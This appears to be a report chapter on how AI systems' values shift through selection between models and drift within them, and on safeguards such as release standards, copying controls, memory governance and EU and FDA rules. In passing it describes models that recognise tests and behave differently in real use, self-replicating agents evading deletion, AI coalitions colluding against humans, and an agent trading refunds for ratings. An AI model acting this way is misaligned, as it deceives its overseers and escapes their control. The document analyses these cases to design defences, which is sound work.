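A system can be stable because its owner froze it or because it acts to prevent changes. The owner can unfreeze a frozen system at any time. A system that resists change could spread if it had some influence over its own training or the design of its successors, because its values would survive where those of a more compliant system would not. Redwood Research expects long-term goals to have this advantage over short-sighted ones, which give an AI little reason to protect its future influence. Honest values could persist in the same way, but so could any fault the system had when it began to resist change.

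## Safeguards that act on which systems spread

A developer can keep its own model stable while the average values of the population get worse. Hendrycks warns that "steering an AI agent is not the same as steering the system". In the earlier example, model A scored 0.9 for honesty all year, but the average fell from 0.82 to 0.70 because use of model B, which scored 0.5, quadrupled. Even if A's developer had raised A's score to a perfect 1.0, the average would still have fallen to 0.75.

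To slow this kind of decline, a safeguard has to shrink the selection term of the Price equation, which is the product of three numbers:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = correlation of *w* and *z* × standard deviation of *w* × standard deviation of *z*

The standard deviation of *z* measures how much systems differ in their values. The correlation measures how closely growth follows those values, so it weakens if success depends less on bad traits. The standard deviation of *w* measures how unequally systems grow, which people can limit by controlling copying. In the example, the correlation is −1 and the standard deviations are 1.2 and 0.16, which multiply to −0.192 as before. The table shows the effect of reducing each of the three.

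| Change to the example | What it reduces | Fall in average honesty over the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 12 points |
| A release standard raises B's score to 0.7 before the year begins | Differences in values | 6 points |
| A quarter of A's users start the year on a new model that is as honest as A and grows as fast as B | The link between growth and dishonesty | 6.5 points |
| A rule stops B from more than doubling its use | Differences in growth | 5.3 points |

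### Standards for what developers release

A shared release standard sets a minimum score that every model must reach before it is offered to users. It excludes the lowest-scoring models, which matters most over many generations because it limits how far a line of successors can fall. In the earlier case where users kept choosing the less honest of two successors, honesty dropped from 0.5 to 0.2 in six rounds. A minimum of 0.4 would have stopped the decline there.

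Hendrycks compares this approach to aviation, where a US regulator approves each aircraft design before it enters service. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. But many aviation rules came after crashes, and Hendrycks wants AI rules in place before disasters happen.

A standard works poorly if some developers can ignore it. If an exempt model started with 1% of use, and its use relative to the rest of the market quadrupled each year, it would have 39% of use after three years. A standard also covers only what its tests measure, and a model that recognises the tests may pass them without meeting the standard in ordinary use. Developers can also treat the minimum as a target. If A's developer saved money by letting the next version of A slip to 0.7, both models would score 0.7 and selection would have no effect on honesty. The average would then be 0.70, the same as it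 ended without a standard.

Hendrycks also proposes that developers build better variants in the first place, beginning with the objectives they train for. Badly chosen rewards can backfire. In a 1908 story from Paris, people gave a dog a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and the dog later began pushing children in so it could rescue them. To keep an AI from taking one value to an extreme, Hendrycks suggests an objective that simulates a "moral parliament". Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, and the AI follows the outcome of their bargaining. If utilitarians had 40% of the seats and Kantians and virtue ethicists 30% each, no group could act alone. The utilitarians might drop a plan to replace humans with digital minds if the Kantians agreed to maximise human wellbeing.

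Internal constraints are a second safeguard. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks each action an agent considers and blocks immoral ones, even when nobody is watching. Developers could also use other neural networks to inspect an agent for dangerous plans. Hendrycks expects selection to weaken these protections. For example, an agent that sincerely but wrongly believed its plan was safe would pass an honesty check.

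An agent with a conscience has fewer options than a rival without one, so a developer that adds one may lose customers if its competitors don't. Objectives and internal constraints determine which variants exist, but not which ones people use. These safeguards would last longer if a standard required every developer to adopt equivalent ones.

### Making harmful traits unprofitable

Liability rules are meant to make bad behaviour cost more than it earns. Suppose an agent makes its owner an extra $50 each time it misleads a customer, and courts trace one deception in 200 back to the owner. Damages would have to exceed $10,000 per case to remove the advantage. If a subtler agent were caught only once in 400 times, deception would be profitable again at that level of damages. Hendrycks imagines companies telling their agents to risk getting caught whenever the fines are smaller than the profits.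 Liability should therefore work best for harms that victims notice and can trace, but it may favour concealment of other harms.

Large buyers can act before anyone has proved harm. A government might refuse to buy assistants that fail a test of candour. If the buyers responsible for a quarter of B's use at the end of the year had chosen A, average honesty would have fallen by 7 points instead of 12. But B's developer could sell those buyers a version that passes the test and leave everyone else with the original.

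Regulators also need to know which traits are spreading. They could require developers to report each version's share of use, and could run the same tests on every version. In the example, they would find that A was unchanged and B's share was growing, so testing A more often would waste effort. If B's growth were steady through the year, a quarterly survey would detect the trend after the average had fallen by 2.4 points, and an annual survey only after it had fallen by 12.

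Monitoring changes selection only if somebody acts on the results. Companies may treat detailed usage figures as trade secrets, and a model running on someone's own computer may leave no usage record.

### Softening competition

Competition can push people to accept risks they would rather avoid. Hendrycks imagines military leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they give AI systems more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing a war if they hold back while their enemy doesn't. They may well take the risk, but neither side would need to if both could commit to holding back. Hendrycks therefore urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove competitive pressure.

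Willis and colleagues' simulation gives some support to this idea. In large groups, cooperative assistants kept more users when people copied success less readily. But weaker selection preserves good traits only if competition was working against them. In a market where customers wanted honesty and could recognise it, weaker selection would slow the spread of honest systems.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the much stronger measure of halting dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe applications. This would cut off the supply of more capable variants and reduce the pressure to rush. Users could still switch between existing models, however, so the average honesty of the models in use could still fall towards that of the least honest popular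 one.

Agreements of this kind also give each participant a reason to cheat. In September 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles to a coordinated effort.

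### AI systems that restrain one another

Hendrycks also suggests that cooperating AIs could band together against selfish ones. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that humans similarly joined forces to stop the strongest individuals from dominating others. Hendrycks calls such a coalition of AIs a "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. If the coalition reliably blocked power grabs, an AI that attempted one would do worse than an AI that cooperated.

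The coalition would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined. Its members might also collude against humans. As a remedy, Hendrycks proposes making AIs depend on people, perhaps by designing them to work properly only while humans are doing well, but selection would favour AIs that escaped this dependence. Hendrycks thinks this dependence might delay the problem but would not last indefinitely.

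The choice of members would matter a lot, because a coalition of copies of one model might go along with its members' misconduct as readily as OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Differently trained AIs might be better at policing one another, although nobody has shown this.

### Control over copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to keep the reproduction of AI systems under central human control, which they say must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. A variant that nobody may copy can't spread, however persuasive or devious it is. They worry especially about self-copying systems because AIs and humans use some of the same resources. An efficient self-copier would eventually take resources that people need, even if it wasn't especially intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, is extremely simple, yet it manipulates the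 mammals it infects.

Rana and Singh suggest rules for limiting copying. An agent couldn't rent cloud computing for itself or deploy itself without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would also keep lineage records covering each agent's instructions, memories, tools and any models merged into it. If one agent acquired a harmful habit, those records would help investigators find its descendants.

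Revocation is much harder once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can make more copies and remove any signature. Complete central control would probably mean that developers could no longer publish the weights of powerful models, so researchers and small companies would lose access to them. Central control would also let one institution's judgement shape the whole population. If that institution favoured the wrong trait, or a system deceived it, nobody else could favour a better alternative.

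Planned retirement is a milder form of control. A developer announces at release when a version will shut down and keeps to that date even if the version is popular. Suppose a developer without such a policy retires one version after 16 months, but keeps a more charming one running for 32 because users protest. A fixed date removes that advantage, along with any benefit from being hard to switch off. However, retirement can also remove the most honest model in use, and it doesn't prevent successors from inheriting the charm, as some of GPT-4o's successors may have.

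Hendrycks also recommends not giving AIs legal rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs survive. He pairs this with a recommendation to avoid building AIs that can suffer or that deserve rights. If developers built such AIs anyway, denying them rights could mean mistreating beings whose interests matter.

### Whether partial containment backfires

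Controls that prevent only some copying could make the remaining copies harder to control, much as an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria it reaches but leaves resistant ones to multiply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, quoted by Boudry, argue that attempts to contain evolving AI will select for the ability to evade containment unless it is "100% efficient".

Suppose a million copies of a self-replicating agent are loose on the internet, along with ten copies of a variant that is better at hiding. In each round, four new copies replace each existing one, and defenders then delete 90% of the ordinary copies and 50% of the evasive ones. The total falls to about 2,900 after seven rounds, even though the number of evasive copies doubles each round. By the tenth round, the total is back above 10,000, and 99% of the copies are evasive.

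The example also shows that containment can succeed without being perfect. If defenders deleted 80% of the evasive copies, each copy would leave 0.8 descendants on average, and that line would die out too. Defenders need to delete every variant faster than it can multiply, with enough margin to handle new variants that hide even better. Smallpox disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone, but Boudry points out that it is the only infectious disease humans have eradicated.

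Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to stamp out, but expects a long stalemate like the one between malware and the people who defend against it. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have still caught up long before every computer was infected. A feral AI would also have to compete with obedient AIs, whereas the large Ice Age animals that humans hunted to extinction had no such allies.

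The history of malware offers some reassurance that defenders can respond to new threats. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because human programmers created most new kinds of computer virus. A stalemate between defenders and threats would still do harm, just as resistant infections kill people even though doctors have not lost to bacteria. Müller and colleagues answer Boudry by arguing for early action. They note that people knew before COVID-19 how new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

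### The trade-off over diversity

If everyone used the same frozen model, there would be no selection between models, but any fault in that model would affect everyone. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault. With one model, there is a 5% chance that all use is affected. With ten independently built models of equal popularity, there is a 40% chance that at least one is faulty, but less than one chance in 10,000 that half or more of all use is affected. The expected share of affected use is 5% in both cases, but diversity makes small failures more common and very large ones much rarer.

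Having several models available also makes a faulty one easier to withdraw, because its users can switch to another. A hospital with only one available assistant might keep using it after learning of a fault.

Models from different companies can still share the same fault if the companies train on similar data or on each other's outputs. A regulator that wanted diversity would have to look at how developers made their models as well as how many models there were.

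The trade-off is less severe than it looks, because the selection term depends only on differences in the trait that *z* measures. If ten models all scored 0.9 for honesty, selection between them couldn't change average honesty, however much they differed in design, training data or price. Setting a common minimum for honesty while letting designs vary would therefore keep much of the protection against shared faults. But developers don't know in advance which traits will matter, and models that match on every tested value may differ on an untested one.

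### The rules at the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment, and a board committee oversees all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

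Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

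These commitments apply to each developer separately. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the signatories' statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Auditors could find excellent controls at both A's developer and B's developer while users move from the more honest model to the less honest one. The audits might not cover honesty, because the risks the signatories named were cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

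The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could narrow the differences between their models. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed modelling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The new body could apply one standard to all its members, but even if every new model passed, the tests wouldn't show which models were gaining users.

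Government testing in the United States also looks at individual models, and developers can decline it. A June executive order lets federal officials examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, called for making these tests mandatory. A mandate would cover developers who would otherwise decline, which matters because a standard does little for the whole population of systems if the developer of the fastest-growing model can opt out.

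Rana and Singh see a similar gap in other frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and the US standards agency's risk framework. These frameworks focus on a system's intended use, capabilities, security and human oversight. They don't by themselves identify when a fixed system has become a population of lasting, modifiable agents on which selection can act.

The new auditors could help fill both gaps if their contracts required more than the accord does. Each auditor could give the same honesty test to every version its client offers and report each version's result and share of use. Regulators could then calculate the selection term across the six companies, though they would still need separate estimates for Chinese models and for open models that people run themselves.

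## Safeguards that act on change within a system

Controls on copying don't stop an assistant's own values from getting worse while it keeps all its users. The within-system term of the Price equation measures this loss, weighting each system's change by its share of use at the end of the period. In the earlier example, what accumulated in model A's memory lowered its honesty by 0.1. Because model A had half of all use, the average fell by 0.05. The same decline in a system with 2% of use would have lowered the average by only 0.002.

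Safeguards can shrink this term by limiting what can change, checking changes before they take effect, or undoing them. If A's developer had prevented half the drift, the loss would have been 0.025. A check that stopped four fifths of the drift would have cut the loss to 0.01. If the drift was steady and the developer restored A's original memory every three months, A would never have fallen by more than 0.025, and the loss at the end of the year would have been at most 0.0125. The average would still have lost another 0.12 as users moved to B.

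### How long a release test stays valid

A test before release samples a system's behaviour in particular situations. If the system's weights, memory and instructions are all frozen, its behaviour in those situations stays the same, but people may start using it in others. Suppose a frozen assistant is candid in 95% of factual conversations and 60% of emotional ones. If 90% of the test conversations are factual, it scores 91.5%. If users' conversations are later split evenly between the two kinds, it is candid in only 77.5% of them. A developer who kept the two scores separate could predict that figure without retesting, but not the score for a kind of conversation the test left out.

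A system can also face new situations because other software changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor releases a routine update that makes its ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because its makers tested it on ratings from the old version.

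If a system changes in use, the results of its release test are valid only until it changes. Suppose each job an agent does has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a note that alters its behavior. The chance that the results still apply to the agent falls to 90% after 105 jobs and 37% after 1,000. Redwood Research similarly warns against assuming that the motives an AI has at the start of deployment will last throughout.

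### Freezing weights and limiting memory

Freezing the weights is the simplest safeguard. An auditor with access to the weight file can verify it by computing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint matches the one recorded at release, the weights are the ones the developer tested. Customers who use a model over the internet can't make this check because they don't have access to the file.

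An agent's memory can change even when its weights are frozen, and experiments have shown that memory alone can alter an agent's behaviour a great deal. A developer can limit what the memory stores. For example, an assistant might store a user's address and preferred language but no lessons about which actions earn praise. A company could also keep each customer's notes separate, so that a bad note affects only one account, or keep notes about a user's private life away from the tools an agent uses for work.

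Resetting an agent's memory by deleting its notes returns it to the state the developer tested, provided its weights and instructions have stayed the same. The reset does not undo anything the agent has learned through its weights.

A reset limits gradual drift better than sudden change. The customer-service agent that learned to trade refunds for high ratings was stable until about its 60th conversation. If its owner had reset it every 50 conversations, it could still have started granting refunds soon after the first reset and continued until the second, at the 100th conversation. After a reset, an agent can also relearn the same behavior from the same experience. OpenAI's agents built a new message board within days of losing the first one.

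### Reference copies, re-testing and rollback

A reference copy is a saved version of the system, including its original memory and instructions, that nobody uses for ordinary work. Testers give the live system and the reference copy the same questions on the same day. If both do worse than they did at release, the test or its scoring has probably changed. If only the live system does worse, the cause is a change in that system since release.

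Smaller changes take more test questions to detect. Suppose the reference copy is candid 90% of the time. Testers need about 60 questions for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70% in the live system, at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 680 for each copy to detect a fall to 85%.

Re-testing makes most sense after a set amount of use rather than a set time, because a busy agent can gather more experience in a day than a quiet one does in a year. If each job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful change and the agent is tested every 100 jobs, about 10% of the intervals between tests will contain such a change. More frequent tests catch changes sooner but raise more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 tests have a 64% chance of at least one.

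Testers also need to avoid changing the agent they are testing. They can run the questions on a copy that has the agent's memory, then delete the copy. Otherwise the agent might save notes about the test and do better next time only because of them.

Rollback means restoring an earlier saved state. If an agent passes a test at job 400 but fails it at job 500, its owner can restore the state from job 400 and lose only 100 jobs of learning. But if a harmful note was already in memory at job 400 and didn't affect any test answers, the restored agent will still have it. Rollback also can't recall an email or delete copies of a note that other agents have made.

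### A design for governing an agent's memory

In March 2026 Lam and colleagues proposed a design that combines several of these safeguards. They call it the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework, or SSGM. It places a layer of software between an agent and its memory, so that the agent can't read or write notes directly. The process has five steps:

1. **Filter what the agent reads.** The software finds the notes most relevant to the task. It removes any that the user has no permission to see, that lack a signature from a trusted source, or that have gone stale.
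2. **Let the agent work.** The agent does the task and proposes a new note.
3. **Check the note.** The software compares it with a protected set of core facts and rejects it if it contradicts them.
4. **Keep two records.** Approved notes go into a working memory that can change. Raw observations go into a permanent log, which allows additions but no edits.
5. **Repair the working memory.** At regular intervals, the software compares the working memory with the log and corrects what has drifted. If the agent's behaviour has become much worse, the log also makes a rollback possible.

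In step 1, a note's freshness depends on how long ago the agent last successfully retrieved it:

freshness = exp(−(time since last retrieval / η)^κ)

η sets how quickly notes age, and κ sets whether most of the ageing comes early or late. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, an unused note's freshness falls to 0.37 after 30 days and 0.14 after 60. If the threshold is 0.2, the software drops the note after 48 days. But each retrieval resets the note's age to zero, so a harmful note that the agent uses every day would never expire.

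The check in step 3 has a similar gap because it looks for contradictions. The note "customers who got refunds gave high ratings" may be true and contradict no core fact, so it would pass. The repair in step 5 might not remove it either, since the log contains the same refunds and ratings. The design should work much better on the user whose taste for mildly spicy food became a love of very spicy food, because the log would still hold the user's own words. The design is therefore better suited to correcting distorted facts than to stopping an agent from drawing bad lessons from accurate ones.

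Lam and colleagues list "goal drift", in which accumulated biases move an agent away from its original instructions. As a remedy, they suggest keeping the memories of different roles apart. This could stop a sales agent's habits from reaching a medical agent, but it would not stop the sales agent from developing them.

The evidence for SSGM is a short mathematical argument that builds on the earlier limit on rewriting errors. If the software repairs the memory every *N* rewrites, the accumulated error stays below about *N* × ε plus any error the repair fails to remove, where ε is the most error one rewrite can add. With ε at 0.01 and a repair every ten rewrites, the limit is about 0.1 plus that leftover error, however long the agent runs.

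The argument assumes that each repair works and that the error it leaves behind doesn't grow over time. Both assumptions need experimental support, but Lam and colleagues describe SSGM as a conceptual framework and report no experiments on it. They propose three hypotheses for others to test: that drift levels off in tasks of more than 100 turns, that access limits reduce leaks between users without hurting performance, and that checking for contradictions makes writing to memory measurably slower.

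Drift is also hard to measure. Lam and colleagues define it as the distance between numerical representations of the current memory and the true record. "Ask before deleting files" and "don't ask before deleting files" might be close together by this measure because they share most of their words, although the second could be disastrous. Testing what the agent does with its memory would be a useful supplement.

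### How the law treats systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Schnurr explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, treats the modified system as a new one.

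The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. For example, a provider might document that a hiring tool's accuracy will stay between 88% and 94% for every group of applicants as it learns. A drop from 92% to 89% would then need no new assessment, but a drop to 86% would be outside the documented range.

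Schnurr points out that providers can influence those limits by choosing how broadly to define the first assessment. For hiring tools and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, under Article 43 the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. A provider could therefore set wide limits and rarely have to repeat the assessment. A July 2026 law has since amended Article 43, but the Commission's page still shows the earlier wording, so providers need to check the exception against the amended text.

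That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The provider can keep selling new units of an exempt design without losing the exemption, even if the unchanged system comes to dominate its market.

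These rules fit general-purpose assistants poorly. Schnurr notes that such assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging a modification. The Act has separate rules for the models behind them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a modification to such a model is substantial if it could greatly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning that made a model somewhat more flattering might change none of these. Schnurr also wants clearer guidance on when a vendor makes a substantial modification by replacing the model inside a high-risk product. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

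In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews planned changes to medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

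Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain a program that reads chest scans on images from new scanners, provided it still detects at least 92% of tumours in a specified test. Under the plan, the manufacturer could release a version that detected 93%, but not one that detected 90%. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the policy, explains that a change outside the plan may still be allowed, but the manufacturer must work out whether it needs a new application, and it usually does.

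The FDA also uses a kind of reference copy. Many devices reach the market by being shown to be equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the new one must match the version the FDA authorised before those changes, so drift under one company's plan can't lower the standard for the next company's product.

Few manufacturers use these plans, which are optional. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. MedTech Dive reported that, as of late 2024, the FDA had authorised no AI device that adapts in use. Experience with the plans up to then therefore came from updates that manufacturers make, and it provided little evidence about devices that learn by themselves.

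The FDA has not decided how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, such as those built on language models. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that these devices may change when someone updates the underlying model. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes one idea, that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's goals for the 12 months from October 2026 include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance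 on managing AI devices throughout their lives.

### Which safeguards detect which changes

The table compares safeguards that act on which systems spread, such as release standards and reports of each version's share, with safeguards that act on change within a system.

| Case | Safeguards on which systems spread | Safeguards on change within a system |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen model with poor values gains users | Detect it, if regulators have both its share and its test scores | Miss it, because every re-test gives the same result |
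| Memory makes an assistant less honest | Miss it, because they test each version with an empty memory | Detect it, if testers include the memory and compare with a reference copy |
| A developer silently replaces the model behind a product | Detect it only if the developer reports shares by version | Re-testing the live product detects a change in behaviour; checking the old file doesn't |
| A model passes on a learned trait through distillation | Lineage records can show which models to test, if they cover training data | Re-tests after release miss it; comparison with the student before distillation can reveal it |
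| A deceptive checkpoint passes its tests and goes into use | Miss it, because its scores meet the standard | Miss it, because nothing has changed and the reference copy has the same fault |

A safeguard that checks a model can miss a change to the product built on it. If a developer silently swapped the model, the old model's fingerprint would still match, even though users were no longer talking to that model. Repeating the same test on the live product would reveal a large difference in behaviour, as it did for the chat version of GPT-5. Finding out whether the cause was a new model, new instructions or less reasoning would then require the developer's records.

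A student model may have inherited a trait during distillation, before its release, so comparing it with its release version would show no change. Comparing it with the same model before distillation can reveal the trait, as in the experiment with agents trained to prefer deletion, but only if someone thinks to test for it.

The deceptive checkpoint gets past both families of safeguards because it neither changes nor scores badly. Finding it requires comparing its conduct in tests with its conduct in real work. Suppose a coding model cheats on 2% of test tasks, and reviewers find cheating in 15% of similar real jobs. If the tasks match, a change in how the model is used can't easily explain the gap, so the model may be recognising the tests. Even this comparison would miss a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises. To guard against such a model, developers would need to find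 the disposition by examining the model's internal workings, or limit the damage it could do.

### What it costs to keep a system the same

An assistant without memory is less useful, but how much less depends on the work. In the study of agents whose tasks changed over time, learning raised final accuracy only slightly, so a company doing similar work might lose little by giving up memory. A patient who had to explain a drug allergy in every conversation would lose more, and forgetting to mention it could be dangerous.

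Checks on memory can also block legitimate changes. If an agent's core facts include a user's address, SSGM's contradiction check could reject the new address after the user moves. Lam and colleagues say that telling drift from a real update remains unsolved. The checks would also slow the agent down. Lam and colleagues suggest accepting notes at once and cleaning them up later, but the agent could act on a bad note in the meantime.

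Freezing a system prevents repairs as well as drift. If a medical device has a fault that harms 50 patients a month, and the repair isn't in the manufacturer's plan, 300 more patients would be harmed during a six-month review. Skipping the review could do more harm if the repair introduced a new fault. Regulators can reduce this conflict by reviewing emergency repairs faster, and manufacturers can reduce it by including likely repairs in their plans.

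The most serious drawback is that a safeguard that preserves a system's values also preserves bad ones. In an earlier example, model B's developer retrained it to be more honest. A rule that restored every changed system to its reference copy would have undone the improvement. The EU's exemption for older systems causes a milder version of this problem, because a provider might put off a worthwhile redesign to keep the system exempt.

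Restoring the old version only when a change is for the worse requires a judgement about which changes are worse. Most people would agree that a loss of honesty is worse, but they would disagree about how often an assistant should refuse medical questions. An automatic rule would restore whatever refusal rate the first version happened to have. It is safer to have each detected change reviewed by people with the authority to keep it.

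The reference copy needs testing too. Suppose a developer compares an assistant with its reference copy every month for two years and finds no difference, then writes a better test of flattery, which both the assistant and the copy fail. The monthly comparisons correctly showed no change, but the assistant had been flattering its users since its release.
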